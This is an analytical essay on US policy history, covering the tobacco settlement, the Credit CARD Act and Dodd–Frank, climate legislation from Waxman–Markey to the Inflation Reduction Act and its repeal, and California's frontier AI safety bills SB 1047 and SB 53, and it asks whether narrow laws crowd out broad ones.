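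Opponents of the deal reply that it would have protected the companies from lawsuits that later damaged them. Its terms would have ended existing suits by governments and barred similar ones in the future. They would probably have prevented the federal case in which a judge ruled in 2006 that Philip Morris and other companies had violated the racketeering laws by deceiving the public, a ruling that an appeals court upheld in 2009. They would also have prevented class actions like the one in Illinois that led to a $10.1 billion verdict, which the state's highest court overturned in 2005. The lawsuits exposed a great deal of misconduct but did not bankrupt the industry, as some opponents had hoped they would.

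Glantz and colleagues add that earlier bargains had turned out badly. In 1965 Congress required warnings on cigarette packs and in exchange barred states and cities from regulating cigarette advertising, a restriction that lasted until 2009. The companies also used the warnings as a defense in court. Pertschuk had helped push warning labels through Congress as a Senate aide, so his disagreement with Glantz was partly about his own record. Glantz and colleagues praise one success without reservation, the ban on smoking on aircraft. Congress applied it to flights of up to two hours in 1988, up to six hours in 1989, and all flights to and from the United States in 2000. It was a narrow rule, passed over industry opposition and without concessions, and Congress only ever tightened it.

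Pertschuk's case depends on whether the chance was real. The companies and the attorneys general supported the 1997 deal, but it never had a majority in Congress. Hatch's bill, the closest to the deal, made no progress. Early in 1998 only 19 senators voted against a symbolic resolution opposing legal protection for the companies, so the part of the deal the industry most wanted was very unpopular. The deal's opponents had helped make that protection unpopular, but Congress might well have refused it without them. McCain's bill came much closer to passing, but it still had to get through a House whose Republican leaders did not want it.

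The advocates' divisions probably did less to defeat McCain's bill than the industry's money and the Republicans' change of mind. Raising the price of the deal while giving the companies less in return also did more damage than the divisions, because the companies then withdrew their support. Koop and Kessler had pressed for both changes, but so had many senators.

### The cost of waiting

Published figures from the time give only a rough idea of what was lost in the eleven years between McCain's bill and the 2009 act. The text of the 1997 deal cites the FDA's estimate that its 1996 rule would be worth up to $43 billion a year in lower medical costs, higher productivity and avoided early deaths. Eleven years at that upper figure would total about $470 billion. The agency also calculated that halving underage tobacco use would prevent well over 60,000 early deaths. Clinton said McCain's bill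 could save a million lives a year, which is impossible because smoking killed about 440,000 Americans a year.

The $470 billion is better treated as an upper limit than as an estimate. It assumes that the rule would have worked as well as the FDA hoped and that nothing else would have reduced smoking in the meantime. But the 1998 settlement imposed some of the same advertising limits, and the price of a premium pack nearly doubled by 2003. Daily smoking among high school seniors fell by roughly half between 1997 and 2009. FDA authority might have made it fall faster, but the agency's forecasts don't show how much faster.

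## US financial reform after the 2008 crisis

In 1998 Congress passed neither the large tobacco bill nor the small one that Republican leaders offered after its defeat. After the 2008 financial crisis, it passed a narrow law and then a comprehensive one. The Credit CARD Act of May 2009 limited the fees and interest rate rises that card companies could impose. The Dodd–Frank Act of July 2010 covered banks, mortgages, executive pay and derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the price of something else), among other areas.

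### The Credit CARD Act

By early 2009 the government had rescued many large banks with public money. Some of them were charging credit card customers surprise fees and raising their rates, and voters had been calling members of Congress about it for months, according to *Credit-card bill* (The Christian Science Monitor, 2009). The House passed a credit card bill in April by 357 to 70. In May the Senate passed a stronger one by 90 to 5, and *Congress sends Obama major new credit card rules* (Los Angeles Times) reports that the House then accepted the Senate's version by 361 to 64.

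The act took effect in three stages:

| From | Main limits |
|---|---|
| August 2009 | Banks must give 45 days' notice of a rate rise and let the customer cancel |
| February 2010 | No fee for exceeding the credit limit unless the customer has agreed to such fees, and no higher rate on money already borrowed except in a few cases, such as a payment 60 days late |
| August 2010 | Late fees of no more than $25 in most cases, and no fees for leaving a card unused |

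The Federal Reserve was already imposing rules that would have required the 45 days' notice from July 2010, according to Associated Press' *Senate passes credit card overhaul bill* (2009). The act went further on fees than those rules did, and the savings came from lower fees.

### How much cardholders saved

Fees fell after the act, but the recession was also changing how people borrowed. To separate the two effects, Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues, in *Regulating Consumer Financial Products*, compared consumer cards with small-business cards, which the act did not cover. The two are otherwise similar. Most banks issue both from the same division and check the applicant's personal credit score for both, and small-business owners are personally liable for the business's card debt.

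Before the act, fees and interest charges on consumer and business cards had moved in parallel. Agarwal and colleagues assumed this would have continued without the act, so they attributed to it only the changes in consumer cards that did not also appear in business cards, a method called difference-in-differences. For example, if fees had fallen by three points on consumer cards and one point on business cards, they would have attributed a two-point fall to the act.

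Using monthly records of 160 million accounts at eight large banks, the researchers estimated that the fee limits cut the cost of borrowing by 1.6% of the average balance each year, or about $23 per account. For people with credit scores below 660, the saving was 5.3%, or about $58. Americans owed $744 billion on their cards in early 2010, so a 1.6% saving would be $11.9 billion a year.

Critics had expected banks to recover the money by charging more interest or lending less. Agarwal and colleagues found no sign of either, and their best estimate of the amount recovered through interest was zero. They could not rule out a recovery of up to 61%, but even that would have left cardholders saving about $4.6 billion a year. The data end less than two years after the main limits took effect, so they don't show whether banks later left the market. An earlier draft put the saving at $20.8 billion,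 according to NYU Stern's *Research Highlights*, so the figure depends heavily on the method.

The act also made banks print on each bill the monthly payment that would clear the debt in three years. That saved cardholders at most $57 million a year, about 0.5% of what the fee limits saved.

### What the order of events can test

According to Krawiec and Liu's *The Volcker Rule*, President Obama outlined his plan for comprehensive financial reform on June 17, 2009. He had signed the credit card law 26 days earlier, so that law can't show that a narrow rule can pass while a comprehensive bill is pending.

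This case is better evidence about whether a narrow law reduces the pressure for a broader one. Any such effect was too weak to stop Dodd–Frank, which created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and gave it power over credit cards and other products.

In May 2010, while the Senate was considering the comprehensive bill, Senator Sheldon Whitehouse of Rhode Island proposed another narrow rule on credit cards. It would have required national banks to follow the interest rate limits of the cardholder's state. The Senate rejected it 60 to 35, according to American Banker's *Senate Rejects Credit Card Amendment*. Christopher Dodd, the Banking Committee chairman who had written the Senate's card bill, said he respected the effort but opposed adding the rule to the comprehensive bill.

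Dodd had a large bill to protect, so crowding out may have contributed to the amendment's defeat, but the amendment would probably have failed as a separate bill too. Democrats from states with big card businesses also opposed it, and a limit on interest rates would have cost banks far more than a limit on late fees.

### A cap on bank size and the Volcker rule

Two Democratic senators, Sherrod Brown of Ohio and Ted Kaufman of Delaware, wanted to break up the largest banks. Their amendment would have limited each bank to 10% of the country's insured deposits and capped its other liabilities at 2% of national output, according to American Banker's *Senate Rejects Measure to Cap Size of Banks*. The Senate rejected it 61 to 33 on May 6, 2010. The votes in favor came from 29 Democrats, Bernie Sanders and three Republicans, according to MapLight's *Wall Street Reform* (2010).

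The Volcker rule was milder than the size cap because it let banks be any size. Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, proposed to stop banks from trading for their own profit (proprietary trading) and from owning hedge funds and private equity funds. The rule became law in July, two months after the Senate rejected the size cap, which fits a contrast effect.

The Volcker rule's earlier history fits this explanation less well. Volcker's idea appeared in a report in January 2009, but Obama's senior economic officials resisted it, and the Treasury's 89-page reform plan that year gave proprietary trading one sentence. Obama endorsed the rule on January 21, 2010, more than three months before the vote on the size cap. Krawiec and Liu call the rule a political concession to people who thought the bill too soft on Wall Street. HuffPost links the timing of the endorsement to Republican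 Scott Brown's winning Edward Kennedy's old Senate seat. Pressure from people who wanted more therefore probably did help the Volcker rule by making the administration placate its critics, but the vote on the size cap came too late to explain the endorsement.

The size cap could still have affected how strict the rule became. Dodd's bill directed regulators to study the idea and consider implementing it, while Senators Jeff Merkley and Carl Levin proposed a firm ban. The economist Simon Johnson supported both their amendment and the size cap. The day after the Senate passed its bill, he wrote in *Focus On This* (Johnson 2010) that the debate over the cap had helped the Merkley–Levin amendment gain support. He thought the 33 votes for the cap showed that more senators were willing to confront the biggest banks.

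Johnson's statement is evidence beyond the sequence of events, and he made it before he knew how the fight would end. But it is one advocate's opinion, and he gave equal credit to Volcker's campaigning. A roll call on the Merkley–Levin amendment would have been better evidence, because it would have identified senators who opposed the cap but backed the ban. Richard Shelby of Alabama blocked that vote, according to SourceWatch's *Volcker Rule*. The sponsors then attached their amendment to a Republican one, but the Republican sponsor withdrew that amendment shortly before the vote.

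Johnson also wrote that the big banks had gone into "overdrive" to stop the ban. Proposals to break them up could have provoked this effort, but the banks had reason enough to fight a ban on their own trading anyway.

House and Senate negotiators put a version of the ban into the final act. The Baseline Scenario's *The Treasury Position on the Volcker Rule* (2010) credits Merkley and Levin with getting strong language into the act, while HuffPost describes the rule as watered down. Both descriptions are fair, since the final text was firmer than Dodd's study but included an exemption that Merkley and Levin had not wanted.

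### How two liberal holdouts gave a Republican the deciding vote

The exemption came from a shortage of votes. The Democrats' first attempt to end debate, in May, got 57 of the 60 votes needed. Maria Cantwell of Washington and Russ Feingold of Wisconsin, both liberal Democrats, voted no because they thought the bill was too weak. A second attempt the next day got exactly 60, and The Washington Times (2010) reports that the last vote came from Scott Brown. Two other Republicans already supported ending debate, so Democrats would not have needed Brown if either Cantwell or Feingold had voted yes.

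Scott Brown used this position to win concessions for banks. *Scott Brown on Wall Street Reform*, a hostile file by the Democratic campaign group American Bridge, quotes Politico and the Boston Globe on two of them. Banks could invest up to 3% of their equity in hedge funds and private equity funds, and negotiators dropped a tax on banks.

Cantwell and Feingold held out, but the bill went ahead without them, which gave the veto to someone more conservative. Kaufman voted for the bill even though he thought it did too little about the largest banks, according to the University of Delaware Library's *Dodd-Frank*. The coalition Americans for Financial Reform, which had wanted the size cap, still called the rest of the bill strong.

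### The rules that Dodd–Frank left to regulators

Much of Dodd–Frank instructs federal agencies to write rules. The law firm Davis Polk, which tracked them for its clients, counted 398 required rules in 2013 and 390 in later reports. Other counts are lower. The Securities and Exchange Commission's *Accountability in Executive Pay* lists 330 provisions on rules, only 148 of them mandatory. The shares below use Davis Polk's figures, as given in Tahyar's *One-Year Anniversary Dodd-Frank Rulemaking Progress Report* (2011), Davis Polk's *Dodd-Frank Three-Year Anniversary Progress Report* (2013), theMReport and Davis Polk's *Dodd-Frank Progress Report* (2016).

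| Years after signing | Share of required rules finished | Share of passed deadlines still unmet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 80% |
| 3 | 40% | 62% |
| 5 | 63% | 29% |
| 6 | 70% | 23% |

The Volcker rule shows why the work took so long. Banks often hold securities so that customers can buy and sell them when they wish, which the act allows and calls market making. From outside, this can look like trading for profit. Congress left five agencies to agree on the boundary. They proposed a rule in October 2011 and adopted the final one in December 2013. The Federal Reserve then gave banks until July 2017 to give up some of their existing funds.

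Krawiec and Liu counted nearly 450 meetings about the Volcker Rule before the agencies proposed it and 947 more before they finalized it, mostly with financial companies and their representatives. Members of the public took part by letter. The agencies received about 18,450 letters on the proposal, but all but 381 were form letters. Public anger had helped put the rule into the Dodd-Frank Act, but it had much less influence once the argument was about the definition of market making.

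A rule on bankers' pay has fared worse. Section 956 required regulators to restrict, by April 2011, bonuses that encourage reckless risks. In September 2024 the head of the SEC told a House committee that he was still waiting for the Federal Reserve, Thomson Reuters reported. A year later, The Advisors' Blog's *Reg Flex Agenda* (2025) reported that the rule had moved to the SEC's long-term list. The Clean Air Act's limits on cars applied unless somebody changed them, but the limits on bonuses don't exist until the agencies write them, so delay helps the banks.

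By comparison, the entire CARD Act was in force fifteen months after Obama signed it. Congress had written many of the limits into the law, and the Federal Reserve had already done some of the work. But the comparison unfairly favors the CARD Act, because it dealt with only one product. Regulators finished 247 of Dodd–Frank's rules in five years, and a narrower statute would have avoided the delays on the others mainly by not covering their subjects. Broad AI laws have also faced delays.

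Long delays also give opponents time to change the law. In 2014 Volcker asked whether the banks thought that "lobbying is eternal" and that Congress might alter the law by 2017 or later. In May 2018 Congress exempted most banks with less than $10 billion in assets from the Volcker rule and raised the threshold for automatic stricter federal supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion in assets. The House had passed a much broader repeal a year earlier, but the Senate never voted on it. Opponents of regulation had faced the same choice between sweeping and narrow proposals, and their narrow one became law with votes from both parties, leaving most of Dodd–Frank in force.

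### How much depended on the crisis

In 2008 the House passed the Credit Cardholders' Bill of Rights Act, which contained many of the card law's provisions, by 312 to 112, but the Senate never voted on it. A year later, after the bank rescues and an election that enlarged the Democratic majority, the Senate passed its own bill with 90 votes. In the Congressional Record (2009), Senator Patrick Leahy of Vermont credited the new Senate's agenda. The crisis and the election came too close together to separate their effects, and the crisis probably influenced the election.

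Dodd–Frank needed public anger even more, since it passed the Senate without a vote to spare. Krawiec and Liu report that officials reconsidered the Volcker rule as the recession dragged on and the public stayed discontented. For campaigners, the two laws are good evidence that when voters are angry enough at an industry, passing a narrow rule need not prevent a comprehensive one. They aren't evidence of what happens when voters are calmer. In 2008 the card bill stalled in the Senate with no comprehensive bill competing with it, so a narrow rule can fail without being crowded out.

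## US climate bills from cap-and-trade to the Inflation Reduction Act

In June 2009, the House passed a cap-and-trade bill to limit greenhouse gas emissions across most of the economy. The Senate never voted on it, and by the next summer Senate leaders had given up on several narrower measures too. When Congress did pass a major climate law, the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, it subsidized clean energy and set no overall limit on emissions.

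### The Waxman–Markey bill

Representatives Henry Waxman of California and Edward Markey of Massachusetts, both Democrats, built their bill around cap and trade. The government sets a yearly limit on total emissions, issues permits that add up to the limit, and lets companies trade them. Suppose two power plants each emit 100 tons and the government gives each of them 80 one-ton permits. One can cut emissions for $10 a ton and the other for $50. If each cuts 20 tons, the total cost is $1,200. If the first cuts 40 tons and sells its 20 spare permits to the second, emissions fall by the same amount for $400, and any permit price between $10 and $50 leaves both plants better off.

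According to *Greenhouse Gas Legislation* (Holt and Whitney 2009), an analysis for Congress, the cap would have fallen to 17% below the 2005 level by 2020 and 83% below it by 2050. Refiners, some coal plants and industries facing foreign competition would have received free permits, and the government would have auctioned a growing share of permits in later years. Separately, large utilities would have had to meet 20% of demand through renewable energy and energy savings by 2020.

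The Waxman-Markey bill would also have limited what the EPA could do. In 2007 the Supreme Court had ruled that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Clean Air Act, so the agency could regulate them without a new law. The bill would have stopped the EPA from setting national air quality standards for these gases because of their effect on the climate, or from requiring permits because of these emissions. Power plants and factories under the cap would not have had to meet separate EPA emission standards. The bill would also have barred states from running their own caps on the same emissions from 2012 to 2017, suspending a program that northeastern states had already started.

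The House passed the bill on June 26, 219 to 212. ProPublica's *House Vote 477* lists 44 Democrats against it and eight Republicans in favor. If those eight had voted with their party, the bill would have failed 211 to 220.

### Opponents who wanted more

Some opposition came from the left. TheClean.org, a coalition of grassroots groups for renewable energy, expected Obama to sign the bill "with great fanfare", according to Buisseret and Bernhardt. It feared that officials and journalists would call the law a landmark, the public would see a "win", and campaigners could no longer rouse voters for the further steps the climate required. Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth also opposed the bill, objecting to the free permits and the loss of EPA powers. Dennis Kucinich voted against it because he thought it too weak, and he voted against the House health bill in November for the same reason.

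The carbon tax experiments described earlier partly justify the coalition's fear, since a mild measure reduced support for a strong one when both addressed the same problem. But the coalition chose a bad time to hold out, because a friendlier Senate was unlikely soon. Democrats were about to hold 60 Senate seats, their most in three decades, and a president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections. Opposition from the left did not defeat the bill in the House, and there is little sign that it mattered in the Senate, where leaders were seeking votes from coal states and Republicans.

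### What happened to the narrower measures

In the Senate, Democrat John Kerry, independent Joseph Lieberman and Republican Lindsey Graham tried to write a version that could win 60 votes. Graham left the talks in April 2010. That month BP's Deepwater Horizon rig exploded and began spilling oil into the Gulf of Mexico. The disaster might have helped a climate bill, but Kerry and Lieberman had included more offshore drilling in theirs to attract support.

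Democrats then tried one combination after another. The Christian Science Monitor's *Stripped down energy bill leaves out 'cap and trade'* compares the process to a Rubik's Cube.

| Measure | What it would have done | What happened in 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on most of the economy | Limited emissions from power, industry and fuels | No Republican would support it |
| Cap on power plants only | Limited emissions from electricity companies | Short of 60 votes |
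| Carbon tax | Charged directly for emissions | Short of 60 votes |
| Renewable electricity standard | Required utilities to get 15% of their power from renewable sources by 2021 | Harry Reid, the majority leader, left it out of his bill |
| Oil spill and energy efficiency bill | Made BP pay for damage and gave rebates for improving homes | Reid postponed the vote, and the bill never became law |

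Reid announced on July 22 that he was dropping the cap. Associated Press (2010) reported that a version covering only utilities had also failed to attract 60 votes. A spokesman for Olympia Snowe, a Republican from Maine, told WBUR (2010) that she was still interested in such a bill but wanted the Senate to deal with jobs first. Democrats then controlled 59 seats, so her vote would have been enough only if every Democrat from a coal state had agreed.

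A contrast effect should have made the cap on power plants look mild beside an economy-wide cap. Senators did not treat it as mild, perhaps because opponents had already labeled the larger bill "cap-and-tax" and the label applied equally well to the smaller one.

The renewable electricity standard is the best candidate for a narrow rule that the sweeping bill crowded out. In June 2009 the Senate's energy committee approved a bill containing the 15% standard, with votes from both parties. Senate leaders didn't bring it to a vote and spent the next year trying to combine energy and climate measures. In July 2010 they dropped both the standard and the cap, according to Troutman Energy Report's *Senate Democrats Abandon Cap and Trade, Renewable Electricity Standard at This Time* (2010). Senators who favored action on climate saw the standard as their last option, according to the Earth Institute's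 *The Policy Buffet, Part 4* (2010), but Reid insisted that it lacked the votes. In September a Democrat and a Republican introduced it as a separate bill. Several Republicans signed on, but the Senate never voted on it.

The committee's bill would also have opened more of the Gulf to drilling, so the committee vote doesn't measure support for the standard alone. A separate vote in autumn 2009 might have succeeded, but nobody can show that it would have. The loss was probably small in any case, because by 2021 wind, solar and other non-hydro renewables supplied about 14% of the country's electricity without a federal requirement.

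Reid's last bill is harder to explain as a case of crowding out. It had no cap and no renewable standard, and it responded to a heavily televised disaster. Reid said he believed he had 60 votes for it. The House passed its own version by 209 to 193 on July 30, and within days he postponed the Senate vote until September. At the time, senators were also considering a Supreme Court nominee, a food safety bill and a jobs bill. If the cap had been the only thing provoking Republicans, removing it should have helped more than it did.

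### Competing explanations for the failure

In *Naming the Problem* (2013), the most detailed account of why cap-and-trade failed, the political scientist Theda Skocpol blames the campaign's design and the Republican Party's move to the right. The campaign's main sponsor was the US Climate Action Partnership, an alliance of large companies and environmental organizations that published its own plan for a cap in January 2009. Harvard Magazine's *The failed effort to enact cap and trade legislation* (2013) reports her view that the alliance relied on businesses to deliver Republican votes and neglected to energize its own supporters.

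Skocpol compares the failure of cap-and-trade with the passage of health reform under the same president, recession and Senate. Health reformers had studied their 1994 defeat and built a network of supporters in the states, while climate reformers were trying to repeat the success of the acid rain program, which Congress passed with votes from both parties in 1990. The comparison is good evidence against blaming the recession alone, but weaker evidence that local organizing would have saved the climate bill. Health reform passed the Senate with only the Democratic caucus, whereas some Democrats from coal and oil states were always going to oppose a cap, and activists in Massachusetts or California would not have changed that.

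Her evidence about Republicans is more convincing. John McCain, who had repeatedly co-sponsored bills to limit emissions and had supported a cap as the party's 2008 presidential candidate, withdrew his support. In the summer of 2009, protesters from the Tea Party, a new conservative movement, confronted Democrats at public meetings. Skocpol, who sympathized with the bill's aims, makes the provocation claim when she concludes that the attempt to pass it "did much to provoke and mobilize fierce enemies".

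The timing fits her conclusion, since the protests grew within weeks of the House vote. But the protesters were also attacking health reform, and Skocpol said in WGBH's *Will the Grass Be Greener in Obama's Second Term* (2013) that the Republican Party had a plan as early as 2006 to discourage its politicians from compromising on cap and trade. The bill may have given a target and more supporters to an opposition that already existed. Economic worries probably added to that opposition. An economist who responded to Skocpol in Legal Planet's *Theda Skocpol on Federal Carbon Policy Design* (2013) had found that Google searches for "global warming" fell in states where unemployment rose.

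Many environmentalists blamed the White House instead. Lizza's October 2010 New Yorker article, *As the World Burns*, describes a meeting where Rahm Emanuel, Obama's chief of staff, made clear that the White House would not spend much effort on the bill unless it had 60 votes. Obama had also announced more offshore drilling before the senators could trade it for Republican votes. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The New Yorker Details Collapse of Climate Bill* reports that Graham felt betrayed by an April Fox News story that cited White House officials and linked him to a higher gas tax.

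White House officials complained to reporters that environmental groups had spent $100 million without delivering "a single Republican", according to Coal Age's *Cap and Trade Barred from Energy Bill*. Environmentalists replied that the long health care debate had left too little time. Senator Byron Dorgan, a North Dakota Democrat, doubted that the Senate had room for "two energy packages" that year, PolitiFact reported.

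Skocpol rejects the idea that health reform pushed climate aside, because the climate bill moved faster in 2009 and Obama rounded up House votes for it months before he did so for health care. Her argument holds for the House but is weaker for the Senate, which was still debating health care in December, when Democrats had 60 seats. They lost the sixtieth in January. A more active president might have kept Graham in the climate talks a little longer, but Graham was only one vote, and some Democrats opposed the climate bill.

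The economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode tried to measure the effect of lobbying on the bill by combining lobbying records with forecasts of how it would affect companies' stock market value. Companies that expected to gain spent more on lobbying than companies that expected to lose, but the losers' lobbying was more effective. EPIC's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value* puts the bill's chance of becoming law at 55% without lobbying and 42% with it. Their abstract, in EPIC's *Ashwin Rode*, puts the expected cost to society of that 13-point drop at $60 billion, which implies that the law would have been worth about $460 billion.

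These figures come from a model of how lobbying works, and small changes in its assumptions could change them. Even if they are right, the bill would still have had a 45% chance of failing without any lobbying. Meng himself, in emLab's *Political lobbying and climate policy*, lists other commonly cited causes, including Edward Kennedy's death, the choice to put health care first and the Tea Party. Several of these depend on one another, so it makes little sense to ask which was the real cause. The safest conclusion is that the bill needed Republican senators and had lost nearly all of them by early 2010.

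### The Green New Deal

In February 2019 Markey, by then a senator, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York introduced a nonbinding resolution calling for a Green New Deal. It proposed a ten-year effort to get all of the country's electricity from clean sources, along with guaranteed jobs, health care and housing. Mitch McConnell, the Republican majority leader, forced a Senate vote on it in March to embarrass Democrats. No senator voted for it, 57 voted against, and 43 Democrats and their allies voted "present" in protest.

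Researchers at Yale and George Mason universities surveyed registered voters about the Green New Deal in December 2018, before most people had heard of it. Given a short description that named no politician, 81% supported it, including 64% of Republicans. By April 2019, support had fallen to 44% among Republicans and from 57% to 32% among conservative Republicans, while support among Democrats had barely changed. Republicans who had heard the most about the proposal were the most opposed, and those who often watched Fox News had heard more about it.

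The fall is large for four months, but it partly reflects how little respondents knew at the start. In December 82% had heard nothing about the Green New Deal, so they were reacting to a paragraph that described it favorably. In the bundling experiment described earlier, adding social and economic measures made climate packages more popular, but respondents heard no opposing arguments. Real voters heard Ocasio-Cortez's name and a great deal of hostile commentary.

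The Green New Deal could have crowded out smaller climate measures by turning Republicans against those too. But most Republicans in the 2019 surveys still supported tax rebates for solar panels and research into renewable energy, so their hostility seems to have been mainly toward the Green New Deal itself.

In December 2020, less than two years after the Green New Deal had become a partisan symbol, Congress passed a law cutting American production and imports of hydrofluorocarbons by 85% over 15 years. These are powerful greenhouse gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners. Republicans controlled the Senate, and President Trump signed the law. It uses tradable permits and closely resembles a program in the failed 2009 Waxman–Markey bill, which had the same final limit of 15% of a baseline. Chemical companies that made the substitutes lobbied for the law, which removed the kind of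 opposition that Waxman–Markey had faced. The case does not show that the Green New Deal helped, but it does show that a controversial, sweeping proposal need not block a narrow rule that industry wants.

### Did the Green New Deal help the Inflation Reduction Act?

In August 2022 Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act, with about $369 billion for energy and climate over ten years, according to official estimates at the time. It offered tax credits for wind and solar farms, nuclear plants, battery factories, electric cars and home energy improvements. It charged some oil and gas companies for leaking methane, but it had no cap and no requirement for utilities to use clean power. No Republican voted for it. Democrats passed it through budget reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate but limits bills to taxes and spending, which by itself would have ruled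 out most regulation.

The case for the Green New Deal's influence is that it changed what Democrats asked for. During the 2020 primaries, candidates competed to publish climate plans costing trillions of dollars. Joe Biden's website called the Green New Deal a "crucial framework", and he raised his own proposal from $1.7 trillion over ten years to $2 trillion over four. Like the Green New Deal resolution, his plan put jobs and investment ahead of a price on carbon. If Democrats had started from a smaller number, they might have settled for less than the $369 billion for climate and energy in the Inflation Reduction Act.

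However, Democrats had their own reasons to prefer subsidies. Congress had given wind power a tax credit since 1992, and the price of solar panels had fallen by about 90% in the decade before 2020. Proposals to raise energy prices had also hurt the party. *How Senate Dems Broke Decadeslong Climate Losing Streak*, from Senator Schatz's office, describes how President Clinton's energy tax failed and House Democrats who had voted for it suffered in the 1994 elections. Washington Monthly calls the party's climate bills, from that tax to Kerry's talks with Graham, "a series of belly flops".

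Joe Manchin of West Virginia, who held the deciding vote in the Senate, was also the Democrat least likely to be swayed by Ocasio-Cortez. He had voted against the Green New Deal in 2019. In October 2021 he blocked a program to pay utilities that added clean power and penalize those that did not. The climate writer Bill McKibben described the program as the heart of the administration's plan. In July 2022 Manchin agreed with Majority Leader Chuck Schumer to support the final bill in return for more sales of drilling rights on federal land and in federal waters.

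The Green New Deal probably raised the Democrats' opening offer but had much less effect on what Manchin would accept. It may have made the Inflation Reduction Act more acceptable to him by contrast, since the act let him spend heavily on clean energy while opposing something more radical. Biden also distanced himself from the resolution, saying in a debate that he did not support it. But no record from 2022 shows that Manchin judged the act by comparing it with the Green New Deal. The resolution plausibly enlarged the act, but there is very little evidence that the act would have failed without it.

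### Repeal and the EPA's powers

Supporters of the act hoped it would make later, stronger laws easier to pass. Subsidies give companies, workers and local officials a reason to defend them, and much of the new investment went to Republican districts. In March 2025, 21 House Republicans signed a letter urging their party to protect the energy tax credits. In July, nearly all of them voted for a budget law that ended many of those credits. The credits for electric cars expired after September 2025, and those for homeowners expired at the end of the year. To qualify for credits, wind and solar projects had to start construction by July 4, 2026 or begin operating by the end of 2027. Congress kept credits for nuclear power, batteries and carbon capture, among others, but added new restrictions.

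The Inflation Reduction Act's subsidies survived for technologies that Republicans already liked, but mostly not for the rest. The new investment had less than three years to build political support. Republicans cut the act without any Democratic votes through budget reconciliation, the same procedure Democrats had used to pass it along party lines.

The other main federal power over emissions came from the Clean Air Act of 1970. In 2009 the EPA formally found that greenhouse gases endanger public health, and it based its limits for cars on that finding. In February 2026 it withdrew the finding for vehicles and repealed all of its greenhouse gas standards for them, arguing in *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) that the act never authorized such standards. In September it also repealed many of its 2024 carbon limits for power plants and, according to its *Greenhouse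 Gas Standards and Guidelines for Fossil Fuel-Fired Power Plants* (2026), proposed to rescind the remaining greenhouse gas rules and its findings for those plants. Jones (2026) reported in *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests* that challenges to both repeals were still before the courts on November 19.

Environmental groups that opposed Waxman–Markey in 2009 wanted to keep the EPA's powers, and the bill's failure did preserve them for 17 years. But Obama's main limits on power plants never took effect, because the Supreme Court suspended them in 2016, and the limits on cars lasted only until an administration that opposed them withdrew the EPA's finding that greenhouse gases are dangerous. Waxman–Markey would have written the cap into law and instructed the EPA to set greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. The agency would not have needed a finding of danger to regulate large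 sources outside the cap. A later Congress could still have weakened the law, and the one that cut the subsidies in 2025 might have tried. But ending the cap would probably have taken 60 votes in the Senate, the number its supporters failed to reach in 2010.

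## California's vetoed AI safety bill and the state laws that followed

California's bills on advanced AI allow a closer comparison than Waxman–Markey and the Inflation Reduction Act, which came thirteen years apart and were written by mostly different people. On September 29, 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a sweeping bill by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. Exactly a year later, he signed SB 53, a much narrower bill by Wiener. Since the author and the governor were the same, the outcome must have depended mainly on what the bills contained and what happened in the year between them.

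### What SB 1047 required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have applied to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. It covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million in computing.

Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, write a safety protocol, publish a redacted copy and be able to shut down the training, the model and every modified version under the developer's control. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. If an unreasonable risk of such harm remained, the developer could not have released the model.

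From 2026, the bill would have required each developer to hire an outside auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. Developers would also have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general. The bill would have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve changes to the computing threshold. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to find out which customers were training covered models.

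The largest penalties were based on the cost of the computing used to train the model. If a violation killed or injured someone, damaged property or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the state could have sought up to 10% of that cost, and up to 30% for a later violation. For a model that took $100 million of computing, the limits would have been $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could also have asked a court for damages or an order to stop.

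Wiener called the bill a "commonsense measure" that put into law what large AI companies had already promised, according to ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. The companies had promised the safety testing, but none had volunteered to let a court decide whether it had taken reasonable care.

### The veto and the governor's experts

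The bill's supporters included Nobel laureates, Hollywood actors and some AI developers, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. Its opponents included OpenAI, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the start-up investor Y Combinator and the trade group Chamber of Progress. After some amendments, Anthropic concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

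Opponents argued that the threat of liability would hurt small companies. This argument was weak, because a start-up that spent less than $10 million adapting a large model would not have counted as its developer. Opponents also claimed that developers could go to jail if somebody misused their models, which was misleading because the penalties for developers were civil.

Newsom gave different reasons in his veto message, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes in its *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025). He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be equally dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in risky settings. But he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted".

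On the day of the veto, Newsom asked three experts to help the state develop rules and promised to work with the legislature on the subject in its next session, according to *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (California Governor's Office, 2024). The experts were Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's supreme court; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley.

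Their group published its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), in June 2025. The group took no position on any bill. It recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, security and pre-release tests. It also recommended protecting whistleblowers and outside researchers who test models, creating a system for reporting incidents, and setting thresholds that the state can update. One of its historical examples was the tobacco industry, which had suppressed research on the harm its products did. The group warned that transparency is often insufficient unless somebody verifies what companies disclose.

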